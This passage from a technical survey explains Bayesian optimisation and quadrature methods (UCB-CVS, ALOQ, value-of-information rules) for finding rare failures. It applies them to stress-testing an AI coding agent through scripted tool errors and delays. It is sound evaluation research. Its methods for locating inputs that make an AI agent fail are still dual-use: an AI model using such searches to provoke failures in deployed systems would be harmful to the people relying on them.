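The left side averages over all the conditions outside $I$. The middle expression does this in two stages, first over the conditions outside $J$ and then over those in $J$ but not in $I$. An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so the best settings of $J$ do at least as well as any settings of $I$. In the running example, the natural test has a failure rate of 0.001 and the best scripted test has 0.5. The same inequality holds if the upper confidence bound replaces $f$, so ranking tests by their average bound also never puts the smaller set ahead. Hayashi therefore assumes that no available control set contains another. Tay and colleagues point out that if the tester can set every condition, the problem becomes ordinary Bayesian optimisation.

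The best settings can depend on what the tester leaves to chance. Hayashi tests the method on a two-condition function with three equally good points, where the tester may set either condition but not both. When only one condition is set, its best value differs from its value at any of the three points. Similarly, the prompt that makes an AI fail most often under ordinary tool replies may not be the one that makes it fail most often under the worst reply.

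The search rule is Thompson sampling, which draws one function at random from the Gaussian process fitted to the tests so far, then runs the test that would be best if that function were the true one. The thesis proves that the average regret of this rule goes to zero for common kernels. It also presents a version for testers who don't know the distribution of the chance conditions. This version uses the frequencies observed so far, plus a bonus for leaving a condition to chance when the tester has seen few draws of it. It did about as well as the version given the distribution in all five of the thesis's experiments, though its proof requires the conditions to be independent.

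### The cost-varying problem and the UCB-CVS algorithm

Smaller control sets become useful again in the cost-varying problem of Tay and colleagues, which has the same aim but gives each control set its own cost. A natural test at a fifth of the cost can be worth running even though its expected outcome is lower. The tester gives up control over which conditions occur, but the test still runs on the system itself, unlike one that costs less because it replaces the system with a crude simulator.

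Their algorithm, UCB-CVS, adapts the upper confidence bound to this problem. Before test $t$, the Gaussian process gives a bound $u_{t-1}(x, w)$ for all conditions. For each control set $i$, the algorithm finds the settings with the highest expected bound, averaging over whatever that control set leaves to chance:

$$U_i = \max_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[u_{t-1}(x, w)\big].$$

In the earlier example with tool delays, suppose that all seven delays are equally likely in use. The natural test then has an expected bound of 1.55, the mean of the seven bounds in the table. Setting the delay to 50 seconds has a bound of 2.19. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

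1. It takes the highest expected bound of any control set, $g = \max_i U_i$.
2. It keeps every control set that comes within a tolerance $\epsilon_t$ of this, so that $U_i + \epsilon_t \ge g$.
3. From these, it keeps only the cheapest control set, or several if they tie on cost.
4. Among what is left, it picks the control set and settings with the highest expected bound.
5. If the remaining budget cannot cover that test, the search ends. Otherwise, the tester runs it, records the chance conditions and the outcome, and updates the Gaussian process.

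The tolerance decides how much of the expected bound the tester will give up for a cheaper test. Here is one step with invented numbers, for three control sets whose best expected bounds are 0.60, 0.66 and 0.72:

| Control set | Cost | Expected bound | Tolerance 0.10 (at least 0.62 needed) | Tolerance 0.05 (at least 0.67 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One condition | 0.1 | 0.60 | ruled out | ruled out |
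| Two conditions | 0.2 | 0.66 | chosen | ruled out |
| All conditions | 1 | 0.72 | qualifies, but costs more | chosen |

With a tolerance of 0.12 or more, the cheapest set would also qualify, and the algorithm would choose it. With a tolerance of zero, the algorithm would use cost only to break ties.

Only the order of the costs affects this choice. If the three costs were 0.98, 0.99 and 1, the algorithm would make the same decisions, although the tester would save almost nothing by giving up control. The tester can account for the size of the saving only through the tolerance, which they set in advance for every step of the search.

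Computing time can also become a problem, because each control set needs its own maximisation at every step. Tay and colleagues suggest leaving out some control sets when there are too many, which is safe as long as the best one is kept. A tester with ten settable conditions would probably have to leave some out.

### The cost-weighted regret and what the theorem guarantees

Ordinary regret counts every poor test equally. Tay and colleagues instead multiply each test's shortfall by its cost:

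$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_{i_t}\big(F^* - F_t\big).$$

Here $F^*$ is the highest average outcome that any permitted control set can reach, $F_t$ is the average outcome at the settings of test $t$, and $c_{i_t}$ is the cost of that test. A test that falls 0.3 short of $F^*$ adds 0.03 to the regret if it cost 0.1, but 0.3 if it cost 1. Regret is therefore low when little money was spent on poor tests, even if there were many of them.

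Their Theorem 4.1 limits this regret. Leaving out logarithmic terms, it states that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_T \le O\!\left(\beta_T \sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i\sqrt{T_i\,\gamma_{T_i}}\right) + c_m\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t,$$

where $T_i$ is the number of tests with control set $i$, $\gamma_{T_i}$ is the most that those tests could reveal about the function, and $c_m$ is the highest cost. For the squared-exponential kernel, the first term grows more slowly than $T$. If the tolerances also add up to something that grows more slowly than $T$, the regret per test goes to zero, and so the best test the search has chosen approaches the best possible one.

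Tolerances of $\epsilon_t = 1/\sqrt{t}$ meet this requirement, since their sum is about $2\sqrt{T}$. A constant tolerance does not, but a separate result in the paper allows one smaller than the gap between the best and second-best control sets. If the expected bounds in the table were the true averages, the gap would be 0.06, so a constant tolerance of 0.05 would be acceptable. With a tolerance of 0.10, the algorithm would keep choosing the two-condition set instead of the best one.

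The theorem assumes a bound on the function's norm, and narrow failure regions tend to violate that bound. It also assumes that the tester knows the cost of every control set and the distribution of every chance condition, and that the chance conditions are independent. The guarantee holds as the number of tests grows toward infinity, so it doesn't cover a search of a few hundred tests.

It also does not show that cheap tests help, because it holds even with a tolerance of zero. A second theorem in the paper addresses this for searches that run all their cheap tests before the first test with the most expensive control set. In these searches, the expensive set's part of the bound shrinks as the number of cheap tests rises, and it shrinks further if the chance conditions vary widely. Widely spread draws give less redundant information, so they rule out more of the space before the expensive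 tests begin.

### Running the cheap tests first

Tay and colleagues acknowledge that a good sequence of tolerances would be hard to choose, so they propose an explore-then-commit version for practical use. The tester groups control sets of equal cost and decides in advance how many tests to give each group except the most expensive. The search works through these groups from least to most expensive, each time choosing the settings with the highest expected bound in the current group. After these tests, it chooses from all control sets by the same rule until the budget runs out.

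They try 50 tests per group, 100 tests per group, and a version in which a group with cost $c$ gets $4/c$ tests. The last version spends about 4 units on each group whatever its price. In their experiments, the most expensive control set always costs 1 and the other six fall into two groups, with three different price lists. Multiplying out shows how much each version spends before it is free to use the most expensive set:

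| Price list | Costs of the two cheaper groups | 50 tests per group | 100 tests per group | $4/c$ tests per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 0.01 and 0.1 | 5.5 | 11 | 8 |
| Moderate | 0.1 and 0.2 | 15 | 30 | 8 |
| Expensive | 0.6 and 0.8 | 70 | 140 | about 8 |

The experiments cover four objectives: random functions of three conditions drawn from a Gaussian process, the standard Hartmann test function with three conditions, a plant-growth simulator with five, and an airfoil-noise simulator with five. Each objective has seven control sets. Tay and colleagues repeat every experiment with ten random seeds and compare their versions with Hayashi and colleagues' Thompson sampling and with UCB-CVS at zero tolerance.

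In the first three objectives, one of the control sets contains every condition, and the two methods that ignore cost use only that set, as the subset argument predicts. Under the cheap and moderate price lists, these methods found much worse settings for the same money than the versions that began with cheap tests. Under the expensive price list, the versions with 50 and 100 tests per group did worse than the methods that ignore cost. The reason is fairly clear from the table. Before they could use full control, these versions had to spend 70 or 140 units on tests that cost nearly as much as full-control tests. The $4/c$ version generally did well under all three price lists, and Tay and colleagues recommend a rule of this kind.

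On the airfoil simulator, by contrast, the methods that ignore cost did relatively well. Each of its seven control sets contains two conditions and no set contains another, so these methods already had a reason to use several sets. The cheap tests at the start mostly delayed the explore-then-commit versions. An AI tester faces the same kind of choice if the test set-up allows either a scripted tool reply or a prepared file directory, but not both. Starting with cheap tests is more promising when the tester can fix every condition but doing so is expensive.

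More variation in the chance conditions usually helped. The researchers used three variances, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08, on conditions scaled from 0 to 1. Among the 42 combinations of objective, price list and method where the variance made a difference, the largest variance gave the lowest final regret 25 times, the smallest 11 times and the middle one 6 times. Wide variation spreads the cheap tests over more of the space, but it also averages out the peaks the search is meant to find.

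A simpler way to account for cost would be to divide each control set's score by its cost. In the worked step above, this would give 6 for one condition, 3.3 for two and 0.72 for full control, so the search would choose the cheapest set. The two-condition set would rank higher only if its expected bound were more than twice the cheapest set's, and full control only if its bound were more than ten times the cheapest set's. When Tay and colleagues tried this with Thompson sampling and with the upper confidence bound, the search kept choosing very cheap control sets and did not converge.

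They had the opposite problem with expected improvement, which scores a test by how much it is expected to exceed the best result so far. The cheaper control sets soon had an expected improvement of zero, which stays zero when divided by cost, so the search stopped using those sets. They tried these methods on only one objective, the random functions, under the moderate price list. But both failures follow from how the scores are calculated, so they probably aren't specific to that experiment.

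### When the tester does not know the costs

Hoang and colleagues make three criticisms of UCB-CVS. First, the cost-weighted regret does not reward saving money. If two control sets reach the same best outcome and one costs ten times as much, a search that always uses the expensive one has zero regret. Second, testers rarely know the exact cost of every control set. Third, the theory covers a sequence of tolerances, while the practical version uses fixed numbers of tests.

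The first criticism seems the most important for AI testing, because a tester can easily pay to control conditions that don't affect the failure. For example, a failure might depend only on the task and one tool reply. Scripting the other replies would then make the tests cost more without raising the failure rate.

Their alternative is to look for the lowest-cost control set that is good enough. The tester chooses a tolerance $\alpha$, and a control set is good enough if its best average outcome is at least $1-\alpha$ times the highest that any control set can achieve. Suppose the three control sets from the worked step have true best averages of 0.60, 0.66 and 0.72. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is 0.684 and only full control is good enough. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is 0.648 and the target becomes the set with average 0.66, which costs 0.2. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the threshold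 is 0.576, so all three sets are good enough and the target is the lowest-cost one.

They then measure quality and cost separately:

$$R^f_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[(1-\alpha)F^* - F_t\big], \qquad R^c_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\big(c_{i_t} - c^*,\,0\big).$$

Here $c_{i_t}$ is the average cost of the control set used in test $t$, and $c^*$ is the lowest average cost of any control set that is good enough. A test that costs less than $c^*$ does not reduce the cost regret, so it cannot offset a more expensive test. In the quality regret, however, a few tests well above the threshold can make up for some poor ones.

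In its first phase, the search uses each control set the same number of times, in rotation, and records outcomes and costs. In the second, it computes a lower and an upper confidence bound on what each control set can achieve. It keeps the sets whose upper bound exceeds $1-\alpha$ times the highest lower bound, and uses the one with the lowest cost estimate. That estimate is the average cost so far minus $\sqrt{2\log T/T_i}$, or zero if this is negative, which favors control sets with few tests. Hoang and colleagues prove that both regrets per test go to zero if the first phase grows with the total number of tests, but more slowly.

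The allowance for uncertain costs is large in practice. If a search plans 1,000 tests and has used a control set 50 times, the allowance is 0.53, on a scale where costs run from 0 to 1. Any control set used 50 times with an average cost below 0.53 has an estimated cost of zero, so the algorithm cannot tell such sets apart by cost. Reducing the allowance to 0.1 takes nearly 1,400 tests of the same control set.

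The rotation in the first phase is also expensive. Under the cheap price list, one round through all seven control sets costs 1.33 units, three quarters of it for the most expensive set. A tester who already roughly knows the prices could avoid much of this cost by starting with the cheap sets, as in the $4/c$ rule.

Hoang and colleagues tested the new method on four objectives, with two sets of control costs, a budget of 100 units and five random seeds. It did better than Thompson sampling, UCB-CVS at zero tolerance and the version with 50 tests per group. For two of the objectives, they added six conditions that have no effect to six that do, so controlling only some conditions could work as well as controlling all of them and use less of the budget. The other methods kept using full control and ran far fewer tests within the same budget. Adding these conditions was a suitable way to test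 Hoang and colleagues' first criticism, but it also favoured their method. They did not include the $4/c$ version that had done best for Tay and colleagues.

In theory, the right length for the method's first phase depends on the total number of tests and on how much the control sets differ in quality, but the tester knows neither beforehand. In the experiments, the researchers instead limited the first phase to 60 of the 100 units. They started $\alpha$ at 0.1 and halved it as the search went on.

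Only Hoang and colleagues seem to have extended the cost-varying problem directly so far. Other recent work keeps the same split between settable and chance conditions in every test. The tutorial *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) treats the chance conditions as a context that the experimenter observes but cannot change, such as the humidity in a laboratory, and aims to find the best settings for each context. This would suit a tester who can see the state of a live system before choosing a prompt, but it does not let the tester decide which conditions to control.

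In simulations on a four-condition function, *Bayesian Optimization of Robustness Measures under Input Uncertainty* (2025) found that one version of its search made no progress when it chose the values of $w$, but its regret fell when they were drawn at random. The paper attributes this to the extra exploration from random draws, which kept the search from getting stuck at a local optimum. So a tester may learn more by leaving something to chance, even when controlling it takes no extra effort. The subset argument against giving up control shows only that controlling more conditions allows a better best outcome, not that it always makes that outcome easier to find.

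### What happens when failures are rare

Nobody appears to have tried these methods on rare failures, so we have to infer how they would perform from their assumptions and experiments. We check those inferences against the running example.

The published experiments are very different from searches for rare failures. Tay and colleagues drew their random functions from the same kind of Gaussian process that the search uses as its model. The plant and airfoil simulators are the mean predictions of Gaussian processes fitted to data, so they are smooth. The noise in each result had a standard deviation of only 0.01. To measure a failure rate near 0.5 that precisely, a tester needs 2,500 pass/fail tests at the same conditions. Hoang and colleagues include the Ackley function, which is nearly flat over much of its range and has a deep hole in the middle. This is more like a rare failure, but every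 test still returns a graded value rather than a pass or fail.

Cheap tests helped in those experiments because each result gave information about nearby conditions, so a few dozen random draws could rule out large areas. In a search for rare failures, a passed test rules out much less. Suppose the failure region is again a box of side 0.05 in three conditions. Even if the tester happens to set one condition correctly, random draws of the other two, with all values equally likely, hit the box only once in 400 tests on average. In the experiments of Tay and colleagues, the conditions left to chance cluster around 0.5. With their narrowest distribution, and a box centred at 0.95 in both of those conditions, the probability of a hit is about one in a million.

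Random draws are therefore poor at finding a failure that depends on unusual values of several conditions. Scripted tests are no better until the tester has some idea which values to script, and they take more resources. The running example shows how the algorithms would handle this problem.

Suppose the Gaussian process treats the 500 tool errors as unrelated, codes a pass as 0 and a failure as 1, and uses the same starting variance, noise and multiplier as in the delay example. At first, every error has an upper confidence bound of 2, so the natural test and the scripted tests tie, and UCB-CVS picks the natural test because it uses less of the budget. Each time the agent passes with a new error, that error's bound drops to 0.60 and the natural test's expected bound drops by about 0.003. With a tolerance of 0.10, the natural test stops qualifying once the agent has passed with 36 different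 errors. From then on, the algorithm runs scripted tests, which each use 5 units of the budget.

At that point, a scripted test of an untried error has a 0.00104 chance of causing a failure, against 0.001 for a natural test. The scripted test costs five times as much but is only 4% more likely to cause a failure. The explore-then-commit version with $4/c$ tests switches even earlier. With costs scaled so that a scripted test costs 1, it runs 20 natural tests, which together have a 2% chance of producing a failure, and then only scripted ones. By the earlier calculation, a tester without a list of suspects should stay with natural tests until the first failure. A larger tolerance would delay the switch, but choosing it well requires knowing roughly how rare the failure is.

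Hoang and colleagues' method does better at this stage. While every test passes, the predicted mean is 0 and every lower confidence bound is negative, so every control set counts as good enough. After the initial rotation, the search therefore uses the control set that needs the fewest resources, as long as it has run enough tests to distinguish the sets' resource use. Here, that set is the natural test.

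It does poorly after the first failure, when the tester should switch to scripting the error that caused the failure. The lower bound for that error is then only about 0.31. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the natural test keeps qualifying until its expected bound falls below 0.28, which takes more than 2,500 natural tests. A person who read the log would switch at once. UCB-CVS would also be slow here, because the bound for an error that has caused one failure is 1.51, lower than the 2 for any untried error, so it would try all the untried errors before returning to that one.

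These figures depend on a starting variance that is far too large for a system that rarely fails. A tester could reduce the variance or start from a lower assumed failure rate on the logit scale. Either change would affect when the switch happens, but neither would provide the missing information about which errors to suspect.

Averaging over random samples of the chance conditions can also miss rare failures. Tay and colleagues estimated each expected bound in their experiments from 1,024 such samples. If the system fails only under a combination with probability 0.0001, about nine in ten of these estimates will contain no sample of it. The algorithm could then overlook a dangerous combination that the surrogate model had already identified. The tester can compute the average exactly for a short list of tool errors, but for a large space of conditions they would need to sample the dangerous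 part more heavily and reweight the results.

The methods also need the right distribution to average over. The version for unknown distributions assigns an estimated probability of zero to any value that has not yet come up. A tool error that makes up one in 1,000 errors has a 90% chance of being absent from the first 100. The bonus for conditions with few observed draws leads to more natural tests, but it doesn't identify the missing values.

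Dependence between chance conditions makes the problem even worse. In an example adapted from Hayashi, a system fails when at least four of its six components are faulty, and the tester can break any three. Normally, each of the others is faulty with a very small probability $\epsilon$, so breaking any three leads to a failure with probability of about $3\epsilon$. But suppose that breaking one set of three causes a fault in a fourth component about half the time. Even a tester who knows exactly when the system fails can't identify that set from tests of other sets, because those all look normal. The only way to find it is to try the 20 possible sets. If the tester could break ten of 20 components, there would be 184,756 possible sets.

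Tool faults that come in bursts and replies that depend on the agent's earlier actions both have this kind of dependence. Tay and colleagues describe their problem as a special case of causal Bayesian optimisation, which allows conditions to influence one another through a known causal diagram. They chose the special case partly because they knew of no regret bounds for the general one. A tester who suspects that certain faults occur together could treat them as a single settable condition, but this covers only the dependences the tester has thought of.

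Even a search that works as intended may not find what a tester wants. Its goal is the highest average outcome over all permitted control sets. If the full control set is permitted, the subset argument means that the search looks for the single worst combination of conditions, however unlikely that combination is in actual use. Making control use more of the testing budget changes which tests the search runs, but not the combination it is looking for. A tester who wants to know which task is most dangerous under ordinary tool replies has to exclude the control sets that script those replies, and then can't learn from tests that use them.

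Minimizing regret also works against finding several different failures. Suppose the coding agent has a second dangerous tool error, which causes a deletion in 30% of runs instead of 50%. Every scripted test of that error adds 0.2 times its cost to the regret, so the regret per test can go to zero only if the share of tests spent on the second error does too. The search may find this error early, while it is still exploring, but further tests of it only add regret. A developer who needs to repair both failures would do better to remove each one from the permitted settings once it is understood, then restart the search. This is easy for a list of tool errors. For failures that depend on a combination of conditions, the developer first has to find out how far the failure region extends, which takes more tests.

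## Searching in a simulator that can set what deployment leaves to chance

With the methods of the last section, a tester could not use scripted tool replies to find out which task is most dangerous when the replies are ordinary. A simulator makes this possible. The tester chooses the replies in each test, then uses the results to estimate what the average failure rate would be if the replies came up at random.

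Williams, Santner and Notz (2000), in *Sequential Design of Computer Experiments to Minimize Integrated Response Functions*, describe the design of artificial hips. The designer chooses the shape of the implant, $x$. The patient's bone properties and level of activity, $w$, vary by chance in real use, but the designer can set them in a simulation. The designers reduced the variation among patients to 12 cases. One simulation takes five to ten hours, so averaging the results for one shape over all 12 cases can take five days. To compare many shapes, a designer has to simulate each one with only a few of the cases.

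*Bayesian Optimization of Robustness Measures Using Randomized GP-UCB-based Algorithms under Input Uncertainty* (Inatsu, 2025) calls this the simulator setting, as opposed to the uncontrollable setting, where $w$ stays random even during the search. Setting $w$ in a simulator often takes no extra resources, so the tester can usually choose whichever value would be most informative.

### Bayesian quadrature

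Bayesian quadrature estimates an integral, such as an average over $w$, from a surrogate model of the function inside it. The method became popular in the 1980s, according to Mahsereci and Karvonen (2026), in *Bayesian Quadrature*, a survey that sets out to give its first systematic treatment. If the surrogate is a Gaussian process over $(x, w)$, the average $F(x)$ also has a normal distribution, with mean and variance

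$$m_t(x) = \int \mu_t(x,w)\,\pi(w)\,dw, \qquad v_t(x) = \iint k_t(w,w')\,\pi(w)\,\pi(w')\,dw\,dw'.$$

Here $k_t(w,w')$ is the remaining covariance between the outcomes at $(x,w)$ and $(x,w')$ after $t$ tests. The mean is the surrogate's prediction averaged over the deployment distribution. The variance measures how far that average could still be from the true value.

A new test at $w^*$ reduces the variance of the average by

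$$\frac{\left(\int k_t(w,w^*)\,\pi(w)\,dw\right)^2}{k_t(w^*,w^*)+\lambda}.$$

The outcome of the new test doesn't appear in this formula, so the tester can work out in advance which value of $w$ would help most. The reduction is large if $w^*$ is closely related to many other likely values whose outcomes are still uncertain.

The earlier example with tool delays shows the difference from a search for the worst delay. Two tests are in, at 10 and 40 seconds. If all seven delays are equally likely in use, the average severity score has a predicted mean of 0.17 and a standard deviation of 0.32. The table gives the standard deviation after one more test, first for equally likely delays and then for a case where 60-second delays make up only 1% of replies and the other six share the rest equally:

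| Next delay tested (s) | Equally likely delays (0.32 before the test) | 60 s in 1% of replies (0.30 before the test) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| 30 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| 40 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 60 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

The upper confidence bound rule picked 50 seconds because a high score looked likely there. When all delays are equally likely, quadrature picks 60 seconds, where the tests so far leave the outcome most uncertain. When 60-second delays are rare, quadrature picks 20 or 30 seconds instead, even though the outcome at 60 seconds is still the most uncertain.

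In continuous problems, Bayesian quadrature needs far fewer tests than random sampling for the same accuracy, because it exploits the smoothness of the function. *BayesSum* (2025), which extends the method to discrete spaces, notes that the advantage persists even when the function is less smooth than the surrogate assumes. Without any smoothness, the advantage is small. If a tester scripts each of the coding agent's 500 tool errors once and averages the results, the estimated failure rate has a standard deviation of 0.001, compared with 0.0014 for 500 natural tests. Both are at least as large as the failure rate itself, 0.001.

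### How ALOQ chooses its tests

*Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control* (Paul, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues, 2016) combines quadrature with Bayesian optimisation in a method called ALOQ. ALOQ is designed to find robot controllers, or policies, that perform well on average despite "significant rare events", meaning rare conditions bad enough to change the average noticeably. A simpler search would optimise the policy $x$, draw the conditions $w$ at random in each test and treat their effect as noise. If it tested many policies a few times each, it would miss most of the dangerous ones, because a policy that crashes in 5% of conditions gets through three random tests 86% of the time.

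ALOQ instead repeats these steps:

1. Fit a Gaussian process to all results so far, as a function of both $x$ and $w$.
2. Use quadrature to compute the mean and standard deviation of each policy's average performance.
3. Choose the policy with the highest upper confidence bound on that average, $m_t(x) + \kappa\sqrt{v_t(x)}$, where $\kappa$ plays the role of the earlier multiplier $\beta$.
4. For this policy, choose the value of $w$ that leaves the smallest variance in the average.
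5. Run the simulator and add the result to the data.
6. Take the policy with the best estimated average among those already tried, choose a value of $w$ for it in the same way, and run the simulator again.

The last step guards against a policy that looks best only because its estimate is wrong.

Before the first step, ALOQ also warps the inputs. A crash changes the outcome abruptly within a narrow range of conditions, whereas the kernel assumes that the function varies equally fast everywhere. Input warping stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others, so that one length scale fits the whole range better. ALOQ scales each input to run from 0 to 1 and replaces it with

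$$\tilde w = \int_0^{w} \frac{u^{a-1}(1-u)^{b-1}}{B(a,b)}\,du,$$

the cumulative distribution function of a Beta distribution, where $B(a,b)$ is the constant that makes the result run from 0 to 1. With $a=1$ and $b=5$, the lowest tenth of the original range takes up 41% of the new one, and the upper half takes up only 3%. A failure region near zero then becomes about four times wider relative to the length scale.

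ALOQ learns $a$ and $b$ from the data, separately for each input. The function can stretch one end of the range, both ends or a single part in the middle, but not several separate narrow regions. As with the length scale, a run of passing tests gives no information about the right $a$ and $b$.

Paul and colleagues have no proof that ALOQ converges. The upper confidence bound has a convergence guarantee, but the guarantees they knew of for quadrature did not cover methods that choose their own values of $w$.

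### Turning the search round to find the worst average

A tester can use the same steps to look for the settings with the worst average. The system under test stays fixed, and $x$ now stands for what the tester wants to compare, such as the tasks given to a coding agent. The tester replaces performance with a severity score, so the third step picks the task whose average severity could be highest. The rule for choosing $w$ stays the same, because its only purpose is to make the average more certain.

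However, the reversed search is less likely to correct its own mistakes. When a developer looks for the best policy, one with an undiscovered failure looks better than it is, so the search keeps returning to it and has more chances to find the failure. A task with an undiscovered failure looks harmless to a tester looking for the worst task, so the search returns to it only while its average remains uncertain. The repeated test in the sixth step guards against false alarms but not missed failures. A tester could reserve part of the budget for tasks that look safe, or use a larger $\kappa$.

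### What the robot experiments found

Paul and colleagues tested ALOQ on a simulated robot arm with three joints, which had to bring its tip close to a target. In the first task, the robot might have misjudged its position and be close to a wall. The configuration that reached the target exactly had a 12% chance of hitting it. In the second task, some angles of the first joint carried a 5% chance of breaking it. Both accidents were expensive. The table shows the median expected cost of the final configuration over 20 runs, with the lower and upper quartiles in brackets:

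| Method | Wall collision | Joint breakage |
|---|---|---|
| ALOQ | 8.9 (7.6–22.3) | 7.7 (4.6–16.7) |
| ALOQ with random $w$ | 16.4 (12.8–25.1) | 15.4 (6.6–102.7) |
| ALOQ without warping | 17.3 (13.6–21.0) | 18.9 (5.8–34.0) |
| ALOQ without the repeated test | 74.1 (13.7–221.9) | 17.1 (8.0–110.0) |
| Bayesian optimisation that ignores $w$ | 40.0 (26.7–42.1) | 100.6 (13.2–106.7) |
| Williams and colleagues | 36.8 (28.3–65.2) | 100.5 (26.3–103.2) |
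| TRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method | 28.3 (27.8–28.6) | 148.0 (146.0–150.0) |

Most of the improvement comes from including $w$ in the surrogate model, since ALOQ does far better than the search that ignores $w$ even when $w$ is random. Choosing $w$ instead of drawing it at random roughly halves the median cost. In the joint task, it also prevents most of the bad runs, lowering the upper quartile from 102.7 to 16.7. TRPO was still stuck on poor configurations even after 10,000 simulator runs.

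A third task dealt with a condition that was unknown rather than random. The policy set the torque on each joint, and too much torque could break a joint, depending on its friction. Paul and colleagues ran a baseline policy, used the results to estimate a probability distribution for the friction, and optimised over that distribution. They then compared three policies on 1,000 draws from it:

| Policy | Average cost | Cost 0–20 | Cost 20–70 | Cost 70 or more |
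|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOQ | 19.82 | 61.3% | 38.5% | 0.2% |
| Best policy for the most probable friction | 28.76 | 67.1% | 28.7% | 4.2% |
| ALOQ with random $w$ | 25.95 | – | 94.5% | 5.5% |

The policy built for the most probable friction did very well slightly more often than ALOQ's policy, but it broke joints far more often. The 0.2% is only two of the 1,000 draws, so the true rate could easily be several times higher, though it is still clearly below 4.2% and 5.5%.

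The last task used a six-legged robot that had to cross a finish line within five seconds. The two front and two back legs each had a 10% chance of being shortened and a 5% chance of being missing, which gives 81 possible combinations. ALOQ found a policy with a much higher expected reward than the version with random $w$. The researchers also ran an ALOQ policy on the real robot, with damage limited to the back legs, and report that it performed well.

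### How rare is rare?

In these experiments, "rare" means a few percent. The probabilities were 12% for the wall, 5% for the joint, and about 4% for the critical conditions combined in the artificial function where they were rarest. Some combinations of damage to the six-legged robot were much rarer, and all four legs would be missing only about once in 160,000 cases. But the reward never falls below zero, so such a case hardly affects the average, whatever happens in it.

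The rule for choosing $w$ also neglects very rare conditions. If outcomes at different values of $w$ are unrelated, the first test of a value reduces the variance of the average in proportion to the square of that value's probability. If one tool error is 1,000 times less common than another, and the noise and starting variance are the same as in the delay example, the rule would test the common error about 330 times before trying the rare one. With the coding agent's 500 equally likely errors, it would test each error once before repeating any, which is the same as the blind sweep through the list described earlier.

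This is a sensible way to measure an average but a poor way to find a catastrophic failure that happens once in a million uses, unless the surrogate model already allows for a much wider range of outcomes under the rare condition. Optimisers for failure probabilities near one in a million, such as the one by Buckingham and colleagues, therefore add importance sampling.

### Choosing the settings and the chance condition together

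Like ALOQ, an earlier method by Williams and colleagues chooses $x$ first and then $w$. It chooses $x$ by expected improvement, computed on the average instead of on a single outcome. It then chooses $w$ to minimise the expected squared error in the average at that $x$. The method needs a finite list of values for $w$, like the 12 patients. It is also slow, because the best average so far is uncertain and the method has to simulate many possible values for it. Paul and colleagues could not run it beyond 100 data points on one of their artificial functions.

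Williams and colleagues' method failed in the arm experiments, but it did better than ALOQ on one of two artificial functions without rare events, with a median of 1.10 against 0.94 (higher is better). So the case for ALOQ depends on the problem having rare events that noticeably affect the average, and its extra steps may not help on an ordinary smooth problem.

Toscano-Palmerin and Frazier (2018), in *Bayesian Optimization with Expensive Integrands*, object to choosing $x$ before $w$. The settings with the most promising average may not be the ones where a single test is most useful. Their method scores each pair $(x, w)$ by its value of information,

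$$V_t(x,w) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'} m_{t+1}(x') \,\Big|\, \text{next test at } (x,w)\Big] - \max_{x'} m_t(x').$$

This is the expected rise in the best predicted average after the test. A test that could not change the tester's choice of the best settings has zero value, however much it would reduce uncertainty elsewhere. The rule is optimal if only one test remains, and Toscano-Palmerin and Frazier prove that it finds the best settings in the long run when $w$ has finitely many values. They also point out that once the older method has tried every $x$ on a finite list, its expected improvement is zero everywhere, and it may keep choosing the same settings.

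One of their experiments simulates New York's bike-sharing system. The settings are how many bikes to place in each of four groups of stations before the morning rush, and $w$ is the total demand for trips. Their method quickly found an allocation with few failed trips and did better than methods that left demand to chance. But when they tuned machine-learning models over five similar subsets of data, an existing method that chooses the settings and then the subset did equally well. They did not compare their method with ALOQ.

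To find out when the method helps most, they generated random functions that varied at different rates. The advantage over the same kind of rule with $w$ left to chance was greatest, nearly tenfold, when the length scale was around a tenth of the range of $w$. If the length scale is much longer, $w$ hardly affects the outcome, so modelling it gains little, while if it is much shorter, a test at one value of $w$ gives little information about the others. In the few cases where the method did worse, it was worse by less than 50%.

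They therefore advise choosing a $w$ that has a large but smooth effect. It need not describe the chance conditions completely, provided the tester knows its distribution and can simulate the rest given its value. A tester of a coding agent might use the number of tool errors in a run and let the simulator draw the particular errors. The count would probably have a smoother effect than a list of 500 error types, but it would hide a failure that only one type causes.

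*ProEval* (2026) applies quadrature directly to generative AI. It uses one Gaussian process both to estimate a model's average score over a test distribution and to find inputs whose severity exceeds a threshold. It sets the process's starting assumptions by transfer learning, reusing information from related problems. This could help a search for rare failures decide where to look first, as long as the new system fails in similar places.

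### When the deployment distribution is wrong

Unlike a count of natural failures, a surrogate over $(x, w)$ lets the tester recompute every average without running another test if the assumed deployment distribution turns out to be wrong. The new average may be much less certain, though, because the search chose its tests for the old distribution. In the delay example, suppose half of all replies turn out to take 60 seconds and the other six delays share the rest. The predicted average only falls from 0.17 to 0.15, but its standard deviation rises from 0.32 to 0.55.

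Often the tester doesn't know the true distribution of $w$ and has only a small sample from it. A search that relies on the sample can then choose settings that do well only on that sample. In an example from *On Practical Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen-Tang, 2021), the highest average on the sample was −0.59, but the truly best settings averaged −0.69, so an ordinary search would choose the wrong settings.

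The remedy in *Distributionally Robust Bayesian Quadrature Optimization* (2020), which Nguyen-Tang's thesis develops, is to consider every distribution close to the observed one and optimise the average under the least favourable of them. For $n$ sampled values, with new probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, a distribution counts as close if

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(n p_i - 1)^2 \le \rho.$$

At $\rho = 0$, only the observed distribution qualifies. At $\rho = (n-1)/2$, every distribution over the sampled values qualifies, so the objective becomes the worst result across those values. The search draws a random function from the Gaussian process and picks the settings that do best on that function under the least favourable distribution.

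A tester who wants the worst settings would take the highest average instead of the lowest. As long as $\rho$ is small enough to keep all the probabilities positive, this highest average has a simple form:

$$\bar p + s\sqrt{2\rho},$$

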